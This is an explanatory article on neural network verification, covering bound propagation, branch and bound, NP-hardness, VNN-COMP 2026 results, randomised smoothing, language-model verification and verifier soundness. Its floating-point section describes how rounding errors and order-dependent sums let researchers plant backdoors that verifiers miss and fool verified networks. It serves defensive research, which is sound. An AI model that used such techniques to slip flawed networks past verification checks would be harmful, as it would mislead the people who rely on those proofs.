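Local robustness means that a network gives the same label to every input near a given one. Suppose the network gives an input x* the label a, and write f_a(x) for the score of label a on an input x. The network is locally robust at x* within distance ε if

f_a(x) − f_b(x) > 0 for every other label b and every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε.

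The double bars stand for distance, usually the largest change to any single number in the input. In a photograph with 256 levels of brightness, ε = 8/255 lets every colour value change by up to eight levels. A verifier has to show that the difference between the scores stays positive throughout this region.

### Bounds for a network with two units

A very small network is enough to show how the main methods work. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and chooses between two labels, "go" and "stop". The score for "go" is always 2.5. The score for "stop" is

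y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

When both inputs are 0, y is 0 and the network answers "go". We want to prove that it still answers "go" for every input within distance 1, meaning x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1. It does if y stays below 2.5 for all of these inputs.

Interval arithmetic, the method that takes the least computation, replaces each number with the range it can lie in. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The upper bound of 4 is correct, but it is more than 2.5, so it neither proves nor refutes the property, and the verifier has to return "unknown".

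The bound is too high because the two units cannot both output 2. The first does so only when x₂ is 1, and the second only when x₂ is −1. Intervals do not record that both units depend on the same inputs.

In a larger network, the verifier uses the ranges for each layer to calculate the ranges for the next. This method, called bound propagation, takes little more time than running the network, but errors in the ranges carry forward. If a later unit computed ReLU(y − 2.5), its true output would always be 0, but interval arithmetic would give a range from 0 to 1.5.

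Linear bounds are more accurate. When z lies between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is never more than z/2 + 1, the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph. It is also never less than 0 or less than z. Together, these three lines form a triangle around the graph, so this is known as the triangle relaxation. Applying the upper line to both units gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

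This time x₂ cancels out, and the bound falls from 4 to 3. That is still not enough to prove the property.

CROWN, a widely used method of this type, puts one line above each unit's graph and one below it. It starts from the output and substitutes these lines layer by layer until it has a single linear expression in the inputs, whose largest value is easy to calculate. The lower line can have any slope between 0 and 1, and the slope affects how tight the bound is. In the example, a slope of 0 gives a lower bound on y of 0, the true minimum, while a slope of 1 gives only −2. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes step by step to improve the bound, much as training adjusts weights.

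Other verifiers use zonotopes. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, defines a one-dimensional zonotope as a constant plus multiples of variables that each lie between −1 and 1. Several quantities can share the same variables, so a zonotope records how they are related. In the example, a zonotope describes each unit's output as half its input, plus ½, plus ½ times a new variable that covers the error. Adding the two units gives x₁ + 1 plus the two error terms, so y lies between −1 and 3. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which describes a French verifier, says that zonotopes represent a network's additions and multiplications by weights exactly, and that only steps like ReLU introduce errors.

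### Splitting into cases

A verifier can remove the remaining error by handling separately the cases where each unit is on (its input is positive) and off (its input is negative). In each case, ReLU is exactly a straight line. If both units are on, y = 2x₁. If only the first is on, y = x₁ + x₂; if only the second is on, y = x₁ − x₂; and if both are off, y = 0. None of these can exceed 2, so the network's answer is always "go". The input (1, 1) gives exactly 2, so 2 is the true maximum.

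Branch and bound combines splitting with the faster methods. It calculates a bound first and splits only if the bound is too weak. Suppose the verifier splits on the first unit. If that unit is off, y equals the second unit's output, which is at most 2, so this case needs no further splitting. If the first unit is on, the linear bound is still 3, so the verifier splits again on the second unit and gets a bound of 2 in both cases. This proves the property with three cases instead of four.

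The saving matters much more in larger networks. A network of 300 units has 2^300 combinations of on and off, about 10^90, which is too many for any computer to check. But many units never change state within a small region. If x* were (2, 0) and ε were ½, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ would both lie between 1 and 3. Both units would always be on, so the network would compute 2x₁ throughout the region and there would be no need to split it into cases. A larger ε usually lets more units change state, and each of these can double the number of cases.

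Early complete verifiers handed the whole problem to a solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying a list of conditions. The best known is Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017. It extends a standard method for solving linear conditions to ReLU networks. Reluplex searches for an allowed input that makes the property fail, in this case by making y at least 2.5. It first looks for numbers that satisfy all the linear conditions, ignoring ReLU. In those numbers, both units might receive 0 and output 1.25, for instance. That is impossible because ReLU(0) is 0, so Reluplex changes the numbers to repair one unit at a time. If it has to repair the same unit too often, it splits on that unit. It ends with either a counterexample or a proof that none exists.

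Another approach uses mixed-integer programming, which optimises a quantity when some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit has a variable that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If these variables are allowed to take fractional values, the best bound for each unit is the triangle again. The methods are therefore closely related, and differ mostly in how quickly they calculate bounds and choose what to split. Branch and bound has largely replaced the older solvers. Its main advantage, as Szász and colleagues explain, is that graphics processors (GPUs) can do part or all of the work.

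Verification has become much faster. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with 300 units and five inputs. Some of the original proofs took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. The 2026 verification competition allowed 116 seconds for each of these proofs.

### Why verification is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a property is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a fast method for always finding one would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. If they are right, better software cannot make verification fast for every network.

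The usual way to prove this is to build networks that encode 3-SAT, the problem of choosing which variables are true so that every clause in a list is true. Each clause has three parts, such as "A or B or not C", and is true if at least one part is. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a particularly simple encoding, with four ReLU units for each clause. The inputs are the variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Together, three of the units add ⅓ to the output for each true part of the clause. The fourth subtracts ⅓ for each true part after the first, so a clause adds ⅓ in total if it is true and 0 if it is false.

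With m clauses, the output can reach m/3 only if some choice of variables makes every clause true. Allowing inputs between 0 and 1 doesn't change this, because Soltanalian proves that rounding them to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. A verifier that could quickly prove or refute "the output is always less than m/3" could therefore quickly solve any 3-SAT problem. These networks have only one hidden layer and one output, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) had already shown that verification is hard even for networks this simple.

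Soltanalian shows that such networks can remain hard to verify even with a little random noise in their weights, so the hardness does not depend on choosing the weights precisely. If noise with a standard deviation of 1/2,048 changes every weight, no verifier can always give the right answer and also be fast on average for every such network, unless computers can solve NP-complete problems quickly with the help of random choices. The proof uses 3-SAT problems in which either all the clauses can be true at once or at most nine in ten can. The gap between these two cases grows with the number of clauses, so the noise almost never closes it. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all networks, but Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

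Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating a ReLU network's maximum to within any fixed factor is NP-hard. Interval arithmetic was wrong by a factor of 2 in the two-unit example, but unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a factor of 1,000 for every network.

Froese and colleagues also studied how the running time depends on the number of inputs. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units in each hidden layer divides its input space into at most roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) regions, and it computes a single linear function in each. For the two-unit network this gives 2², or four, the four cases above. One can verify a network by checking every region, and Froese and colleagues showed that, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no method could do much better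 in general.

AI systems refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, so this lower bound has lost its support, though nobody has shown that the bound itself is false. The proof that verification is NP-hard doesn't depend on the hypothesis and still holds. The refutation also doesn't provide a fast verifier, because the new 3-SAT algorithm takes less than exponential time but may still be far too slow in practice. Using it would also require translating a network into a 3-SAT problem with many variables for each weight and unit, and that problem could easily be large enough to cancel the gain in speed.

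### The 2026 verification competition

Typical networks may be much easier to verify than the worst ones, so finding out how far verifiers reach depends partly on experiment. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of an annual competition held since 2020. The organisers ran 13 tools on rented computers of equal cost. For each instance, a tool gets a network, a property and a time limit. It earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing if it runs out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, since verifiers do make mistakes.

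The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances (94%) in the main part of the competition, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and the β in its name refers to a way of using the conditions from each split to tighten the bounds. It also won in 2025, when there were 16 main benchmarks instead of 24 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Vibecheck came second in 2026, solving 3,108 instances. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

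The 94% depends heavily on how many instances of each kind the competition happened to include, so it is not the chance that a verifier will succeed on a property somebody cares about. Nearly a third of the instances (1,080) concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. The people who proposed several other benchmarks deliberately removed easy cases.

The largest network is VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters, but it is used in only 18 instances, some of which allow changes to just one pixel. Most of the other image classifiers have between a hundred thousand and a few million parameters. The vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, have about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers. A standard vision transformer has 12 layers and 86 million parameters, over a thousand times as many. The proposers also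 replaced one of the transformers' usual components with a simpler one, and these transformers classified only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant, searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if these fail. It never splits the problem into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but proved only 544 properties, 27% as many. Some of this gap arose because SuperSimple had results for fewer benchmarks. Still, it seems that ordinary attacks already find most of the counterexamples, and that sophisticated methods are needed mainly for proofs.

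Some properties concern control systems rather than small changes to a picture. One benchmark contains networks used to certify the safety of a simulated system, such as one that balances a pole. The property must hold in every state the system can reach within set limits, not only near one example. The networks are small, with between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, so it is practical to divide the whole input space into small pieces and prove the property for each one.

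Memory is another limit. Computing linear bounds takes much more memory than running the network, because the verifier has to store how each unit depends on many others. The largest GPU in the competition had 24 gigabytes of memory. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes how to divide this work among several GPUs, using techniques that AI companies developed for training large models. This allows verifiers to handle larger networks, but it does not reduce the number of cases they have to check.

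### Certified training

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. The formula 2·ReLU(x₁) has the same maximum as the two-unit network when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives its exact maximum, 2, because x₁ appears only once. Certified training calculates bounds on the network's scores for all inputs near each example and adjusts the weights to improve the worst of these scores. This favours networks like 2·ReLU(x₁), whose calculated bounds are close to the true values.

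Researchers measure the result by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks with a leading method that combines interval bounds with adversarial training. The datasets included CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 pictures per network.

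| Pictures and distance | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

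Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out. Kaulen argues that verification is becoming a bottleneck, because better training is of limited use if nobody can prove the resulting guarantees in a reasonable time. For example, we still do not know which of two CIFAR-10 networks is more robust at 2/255, even after up to 1,000 seconds on each picture. The wide network's certified accuracy is about six points lower than the narrower one's, but its true robust accuracy would be 74.6% if it were robust on every picture that timed out, while the narrower network's is at most 72.6%.

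At 8/255 there is much less uncertainty, because the verifier ran out of time on only 1.3% of the pictures. It proved robustness for 35.5%, and for almost all the rest, either the network misclassified the original picture or a counterexample exists. The network's true robustness is therefore at most about 37%, so even a perfect verifier would hardly improve the result.

Other networks appear far more robust. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported that a network they had trained on adversarial examples correctly classified about 74% of CIFAR-10 pictures under a standard collection of attacks at the same distance, and about 94% of unaltered pictures. The 74% is not directly comparable with the certified 35.5%, because accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on robustness, and later attacks have overturned many such results. The certified figure is a lower limit that no future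 attack on the same mathematical network can reduce.

Even so, I don't think overoptimistic testing explains the gap. Kaulen's network actually fails on most pictures, whereas attackers have not made Bartoldson's fail nearly as often. Training a network to have tight bounds seems to rule out many of the functions that would classify pictures well. A developer who insists on a proof at this distance currently has to accept a network that misclassifies 43% of ordinary pictures.

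### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids most of these limits on size, because it does not analyse the inside of the network at all. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, asks the network to label them, and answers with the most common label. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved how robust this vote is. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the winning label has a probability p of more than half. Then no change to the input smaller than

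R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can make another label win. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel.

The theorem works because the noisy copies of two similar pictures overlap heavily. Moving the picture a distance r shifts the cloud of noisy copies by r, so if r is small, the winning label cannot lose much of its share, however the network behaves. In the worst case, its probability falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. This stays above one half as long as r is less than R.

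Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so a program estimates it from a sample. Suppose 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label. Then p is at least 0.989 with 99.9% confidence, and with σ = 0.25 the guaranteed distance is about 0.57. The distance follows from p by mathematical proof, but the value of p comes from a test. There is up to a 0.1% chance that the test overestimates p, so we might expect up to ten of every 10,000 such certificates to rest on an overestimate.

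This is an unusually good kind of test. The program generates the noise itself, so the trials are independent and come from exactly the distribution that the theorem requires. Nobody needs to check the "right answer" by hand either, because it is the label that most copies receive.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of pictures at a distance of 0.5 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that was far too large for other methods at the time. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values, and if all of them change by the same amount, the guarantee covers a change of only about a third of one brightness level in each. It covers larger changes if they affect only a few pixels.

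Smoothing has other drawbacks. The guarantee applies to the vote, not the original network, so each certified answer can take 100,000 runs. The number of runs also limits the certified distance R. Even if the network gives the same answer for all 100,000 noisy copies, the test shows only that p is at least 0.99993, which makes R 3.8σ. Increasing σ extends this distance, but the extra noise also hides details that the network needs to recognise the picture.

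Some tools in the verification competition involve a similar compromise. NNV and n2v, both from Vanderbilt University, include a statistical method for networks too large for their exact ones. Ladner and colleagues note that the statistical method provides only probabilistic guarantees.

### Language models

Language models are harder to verify than image classifiers, partly because of their inputs. A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, so a verifier that can only submit inputs and read the outputs would have to try nearly all of them. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens.

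Most researchers therefore work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent its tokens. They prove that the output stays the same when these numbers change slightly, the same method they use for pixels in images. But a small region around an embedding may not contain the embedding of any other token, so the proof may not cover any change that a user could type.

The second difficulty is attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each token influences the others. A ReLU network only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but attention multiplies numbers that all depend on the input. It then turns the results into shares that add up to 1. Intervals lose the fact that the shares add up to 1, just as they lost the connection between the two units. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the shares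 of three tokens lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. The lowest values add up to 1, so they are the only possible shares, and the first token always has the largest. The intervals alone would also allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues used a more flexible kind of zonotope that keeps this condition, and applied it to the small version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. They tried to prove that a slight change to the embeddings would not change the model's choice of next token. They succeeded for 45 of 50 inputs when they compared only the 20 most likely tokens, and for 20 of 50 when they compared the full vocabulary.

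This is a real advance in scale, but the results do not cover replacing even one word, because the changes they allowed were, by their own measurements, only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. Their method also approximates the network by a linear function, and they estimated the error by sampling, then doubled the estimate for safety. The result is therefore part proof and part test, as in randomised smoothing, but here no theorem gives the probability that it is wrong. They searched for counterexamples to 450 results on GPT-2 and a smaller model, and found none.

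Zhang and colleagues' other figures show how quickly the bounds weaken. They tested whether a part of GPT-2's second layer would keep attending most to the same token after a small change to the input. An attack failed to change this in 78% of cases, and they could certify 48%. In a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, with an even smaller change to the input, the attack failed in 91% of cases but they could certify only 41%, and each input took about 45 minutes. CROWN certified less than 1% in both models.

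Other work in 2026 has focused on parts of a model. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) derives bounds for single attention heads in models like GPT-2, where each head computes one set of shares. It finds that the error of interval bounds for attention shrinks only in proportion to the size of the region. The two-unit network has the same problem. If we limit its inputs to between −0.1 and 0.1, the interval bound falls to 0.4 and the true maximum falls to 0.2, so the bound is still twice the maximum. *ZonoGPT* (2026), by members of the team behind the verifier NeuralSAT, begins to adapt these methods to larger GPT models.

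Researchers often train a second, more readable network to imitate one layer of a language model, and then study the imitation. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used a verifier to prove a limit on how much the imitation can differ from the original layer when someone replaces words with synonyms. Verifiers cannot yet follow all the possible replacements through a whole model from the first layer, so Ladner and Althoff built a separate input region for each layer from the values that particular replacements produced there. The proof covers that region, but they did not prove that the region contains everything the layer might receive. Training the imitation with verification in mind reduced the proven limit by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2, so certified training may help here too.

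A different strategy is to change the model until a solver can handle it. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes the part of a GPT-2-style model that performs one narrow task and replaces its attention with short programs. A solver then checks that the programs behave correctly on every input in a limited set. The result is exact, but it applies only to the modified model, on that task and that set of inputs.

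Developers could also build in a limit on how fast a model's output can change, so that robustness would follow from the design. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues against this for language models. A model often has to pay close attention to one token and almost none to its neighbours, and a small change in the text, such as adding "not", can rightly reverse the answer. A strict limit would prevent such sharp distinctions. A limit calculated over many layers would also greatly overstate how fast the model's output actually changes.

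## Can the answer of a neural network verifier be trusted?

When a verifier reports that a property fails, it also gives a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. A report that the property holds usually comes with nothing to check, so the verifier and every library it calls become part of the trusted computing base. Six of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, for example, could call Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program.

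### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues published results showing where this happened.

| Tool | Errors | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Sentence classifiers (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Sentence classifiers (86) |
| nnenum | 58 | Sentence classifiers (54) |
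| SuperSimple | 14 | Networks that encode logic formulas (14) |
| ACT | 10 | Classifiers of distorted digits (7) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators (2) |
| CORA | 1 | Networks that encode logic formulas (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | Networks with hidden counterexamples (1) |

These totals combine false proofs with missing or faulty counterexamples. The counterexample errors are much less dangerous because a user can detect them by running the network, and most of Agate's errors seem to be of this kind. Its developer, David Shriver, blames part of its poor result on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, and the organisers accepted none of its counterexamples. Other tools found counterexamples to 662 properties of the sentence classifiers, almost exactly the number of errors Agate made there. Agate probably found most of these counterexamples but wrote them out incorrectly.

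The error by the winner, α,β-CROWN, was probably also a faulty counterexample. It occurred on a property that no tool settled, so nobody could have contradicted a proof there. For most of the other tools, the totals do not show which kind of error they made. The penalties were heavy. NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points for 963 right answers on the sentence classifiers but lost 12,900 for its 86 errors.

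The table may also leave out some false proofs, because the organisers accept a reported proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of the vision transformers and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. This is surprising because, on 200 properties of ordinary image classifiers, ACT proved 35 and α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT may have an unusually good method for transformers, or it may have a bug. The competition results don't show which, because the people who proposed the transformer benchmark had removed most of the properties for which an attack could find counterexamples. They warned that the benchmark might therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

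SobolBox received credit for 204 proofs, although it doesn't prove anything. It samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if all the outputs it has found are within the allowed range. These answers are test results, and its developer, Sarthak Das, describes them as "high-confidence but unsound". They still earned SobolBox a perfect score on two of the benchmarks.

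### Test problems with known answers

To catch false proofs more reliably, testers need properties whose answers they already know. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built 100 such properties from logic formulas with between 2 and 100 variables, half of which can be made true. He turned each formula into a ReLU network with two outputs. One output reaches 1 when the inputs make the formula true. The other becomes positive if any input lies between 0 and 1, so a verifier can't use a "half true" value as a counterexample.

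α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Bright and Vibecheck answered all 100 correctly. All of SuperSimple's 14 errors were on formulas that can be made true, so either it reported false proofs or its counterexamples did not quite satisfy the conditions.

These networks have only one hidden layer and look nothing like image classifiers. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes a way to plant counterexamples in more typical networks. Most verifiers start with an ordinary attack, and if it succeeds, the code that constructs proofs never runs, so the counterexamples have to be hard for an attack to find. The benchmark's developers chose some inputs in advance and trained each network to misclassify them while classifying almost all nearby inputs correctly. They hid 206 counterexamples in 26 networks of several designs, and testers can keep the locations secret from verifier developers.

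Kaulen and colleagues explain that every property in this benchmark had a counterexample in the 2025 competition, so a reported proof probably meant a bug. But a tool that never reported a proof would have passed. The 2026 version had 60 properties, and five tools each proved 14. α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the benchmark, found counterexamples to 45. Vibecheck found 39, PyRAT seven and CORA none, but none of the three was penalised. NeuralSAT made eight errors, all on properties with known counterexamples.

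In another test, which needs no planted counterexamples, ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the numbers inside the network fall within the bounds ACT has calculated. In the small network from the previous section, the output y is at most 2 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. If a buggy verifier calculated that y is at most 1.5, it would still correctly report that y stays below 2.5. But running the network on the input (1, 1) would expose the bug, because y is then 2.

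Agreement between verifiers is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they can make the same mistake, as separately written programs can. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN both calculate bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, and Bright implements several of the same published methods.

### Checking a counterexample

Even a counterexample can be disputed if it only just violates the property. Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 2.0001 in the small network, which is true because the maximum is 2. Before 2026, the organisers allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples slightly outside the stated limits. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, a tool could offer (1.0001, 1), where y is 2.0002. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct.

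The organisers now require a counterexample's input to satisfy the stated limits exactly. They ignore the tool's reported output and run the network themselves, using fixed versions of the software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and overrules any reported proof. If the output is within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that this is a compromise, because a different computer might compute an output on the other side of the threshold.

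A tool can also misread the property it is meant to check. The old format for properties had no precise syntax and no standard program for reading it, so every developer wrote their own, and the tools differed in small ways. Agate's reader could not handle strict inequalities, which use "less than" rather than "at most". In the small network, y is at most 2, but it is false that y is less than 2. The competition introduced a new format in 2026, with a formal grammar and shared programs for reading it.

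### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

A verifier with no bugs can still be wrong about the network people use. Verifiers model a network's calculations with real numbers, but computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits. Single precision keeps 24, so above 2^24, or 16,777,216, it can represent only even whole numbers.

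The result of a floating-point sum can depend on the precision and the order of the operations. Double precision correctly gives 1 for 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. In single precision, 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24, and subtracting 2^24 leaves 0. Reordering the sum as 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 even in single precision. Each unit in a network may add up thousands of products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the network handles at once. On parallel hardware, the order can even change from one run to the next.

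Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to use rounding errors against MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They worked with image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. They took a picture that MIPVerify reported as robust and dimmed it until reducing the brightness factor by another ten-millionth would have changed the verifier's answer. They then used the verifier to find the altered version of the dimmed picture that was closest to being misclassified, and made tiny random changes to it until rounding errors caused the network to give it a different label.

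Jia and Rinard did this for five ways of computing the same layers in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Each way produced different rounding errors, so each needed its own adversarial pictures. They also showed that someone who can choose the network's weights can make CROWN, the method based on linear bounds, give wrong results.

An ordinary photograph is very unlikely to be as close to the limit as these dimmed pictures. For an honestly trained network, the attack is therefore a reason to distrust proofs with almost no margin, not most proofs. The danger is greater if a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from a source it does not trust.

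Szász and colleagues examined this case in 2025 by building networks that behave differently on different computers. One part of such a network calculates a sum like 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, and the result determines whether the rest of the network works normally or gives wrong labels. Their network for recognising handwritten digits was 98.11% accurate in one precision and 0.11% in the other.

Other networks were built so that their output depends on the order in which numbers are added. When PyTorch ran one of these on a graphics processor, its accuracy was 0.11% with one picture at a time and 98.11% with ten. Testing it only in batches of ten would not have revealed the low accuracy on single pictures.

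Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. Every configuration missed the backdoor that depended on precision and the hardest of the three that depended on order. All ten caught the easiest order-dependent backdoor, and four caught the middle one, though they regard this as luck. The hardest order-dependent backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments where they ran it, so missing it was only a potential danger. The precision backdoor did activate, as planned.

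The hardest backdoor adds 512 ones and 2^53, then subtracts 2^53, in double precision. If the computer adds the ones first, the answer is 512. If it starts with 2^53, rounding removes every 1 and the answer is 0. A verifier that uses the usual order calculates a narrow range around 512 that excludes the 0.

Szász and colleagues also proved that this problem is general. Careful interval arithmetic rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so its range always contains the exact real-number answer. If the verifier follows the same order and precision as the deployed network, the range contains the deployed answer too. But if the computer may add the numbers in any order, a verifier using the wrong order will miss a possible answer for some sums. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not fix this. Linear bounds and zonotopes have the same weakness, because for a sum of fixed numbers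 they reduce to interval arithmetic.

More exact verification does not help, because it analyzes the theoretical network and not the computer's calculation. A verifier with perfect arithmetic would correctly find that the sum is 512 and that the backdoor stays closed, but the computer could still calculate 0 and open it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) calls this difference the implementation gap. It is a new form of the gap between program and machine that Fetzer and Barwise discussed in the 1980s.

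These backdoors require enormous weights, which ordinary training is unlikely to produce and an inspector might notice. Rounding can also matter without a backdoor. Szász and colleagues cite Shanmugavelu and colleagues, who created adversarial inputs just by changing the order of operations.

### Proofs about the deployed network

Developers can avoid much of the problem by running the network with whole numbers or fixed-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits after the point. Adding these numbers gives the same answer in any order, provided that no sum is too large for the machine. Jia and Rinard recommend this approach, and Szász and colleagues consider it promising. However, rounding the weights can make the network less accurate, and verifying the rounded network's exact behaviour can be harder in theory. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in 2021 that this verification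 is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe makes it harder than the NP-complete problem for ReLU networks.

Another remedy is to fix the precision, the rounding rules and the order of every operation, and make the verifier follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues showed that interval arithmetic is then sound for the deployed network. The developer has to give up hardware and software that reorder operations to save time. The proof also covers only that configuration, so even changing the number of images per batch might require a new one.

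A verifier can also leave room for every possible order. According to a standard result in numerical analysis, adding n numbers in any order produces an error of at most about

(n − 1) × u × S,

where S is the sum of their sizes, ignoring minus signs, and u is 2^−24 in single precision. For 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, n is 3 and S is about 2^25, so the error is at most about 4. The computed answer must lie between about −3 and 5, a range that includes both 0 and 1. A verifier that made this allowance would not miss the backdoor.

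Szász and colleagues expect sound verification of deployed networks to require an impractical amount of computation without strong assumptions about the environment. They suspect that finding the order of calculation with the largest or smallest result is NP-hard. But a verifier needs only a range wide enough to contain every result, and the formula provides one with little computation. For a unit that adds 1,000 products of about 1 each, the allowance is about 0.06, usually far more than the real error. The allowances from each layer also widen the ranges in the next, so the verifier will return "unknown" more often. Developers still need to know the precision and the method of calculation. Jia and Rinard noted that this kind of bound suits direct sums of products, and that nobody had studied how well it extends to faster methods that rearrange the calculation.

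Some verifiers already partly account for rounding. For example, PyRAT's developers say that it is sound in floating-point arithmetic on an ordinary processor, but they do not claim this for graphics processors, which it can also use to handle larger networks.

Finally, people can verify the program that runs the network instead of a mathematical description of it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents 912 such problems, written in C, and uses them to test eight general-purpose software verifiers. This approach accounts for rounding, but the verifier must handle every operation in the code. The largest network in the collection has 170,000 parameters, while the largest in the 2026 competition has 138 million.

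### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier's answer is easier to trust if the verifier also produces a proof that a small, separate program can check, as in a proof assistant.

The four cases for the small network in the previous section are an example of such a proof, for the claim that y stays below 2.5.

- If both units are on, y = 2x₁. Multiplying x₁ ≤ 1 by 2 gives y ≤ 2.
- If only the first is on, y = x₁ + x₂. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
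- If only the second is on, y = x₁ − x₂. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
- If both are off, y = 0.

The verifier needs to record only the cases and the multiplier for each inequality. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, then does the multiplication and addition. Farkas' lemma shows that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. The checker needs only arithmetic, which it can do with exact fractions, even if finding the multipliers takes a sophisticated solver.

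Omri Isac, Clark Barrett, Min Zhang and Guy Katz added proof production to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). They tested it on the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 parameters each, and reported that it almost always produced proofs and slowed the verifier only slightly. The proofs can become very long, because a property that takes a million cases to prove needs a million lists of multipliers.

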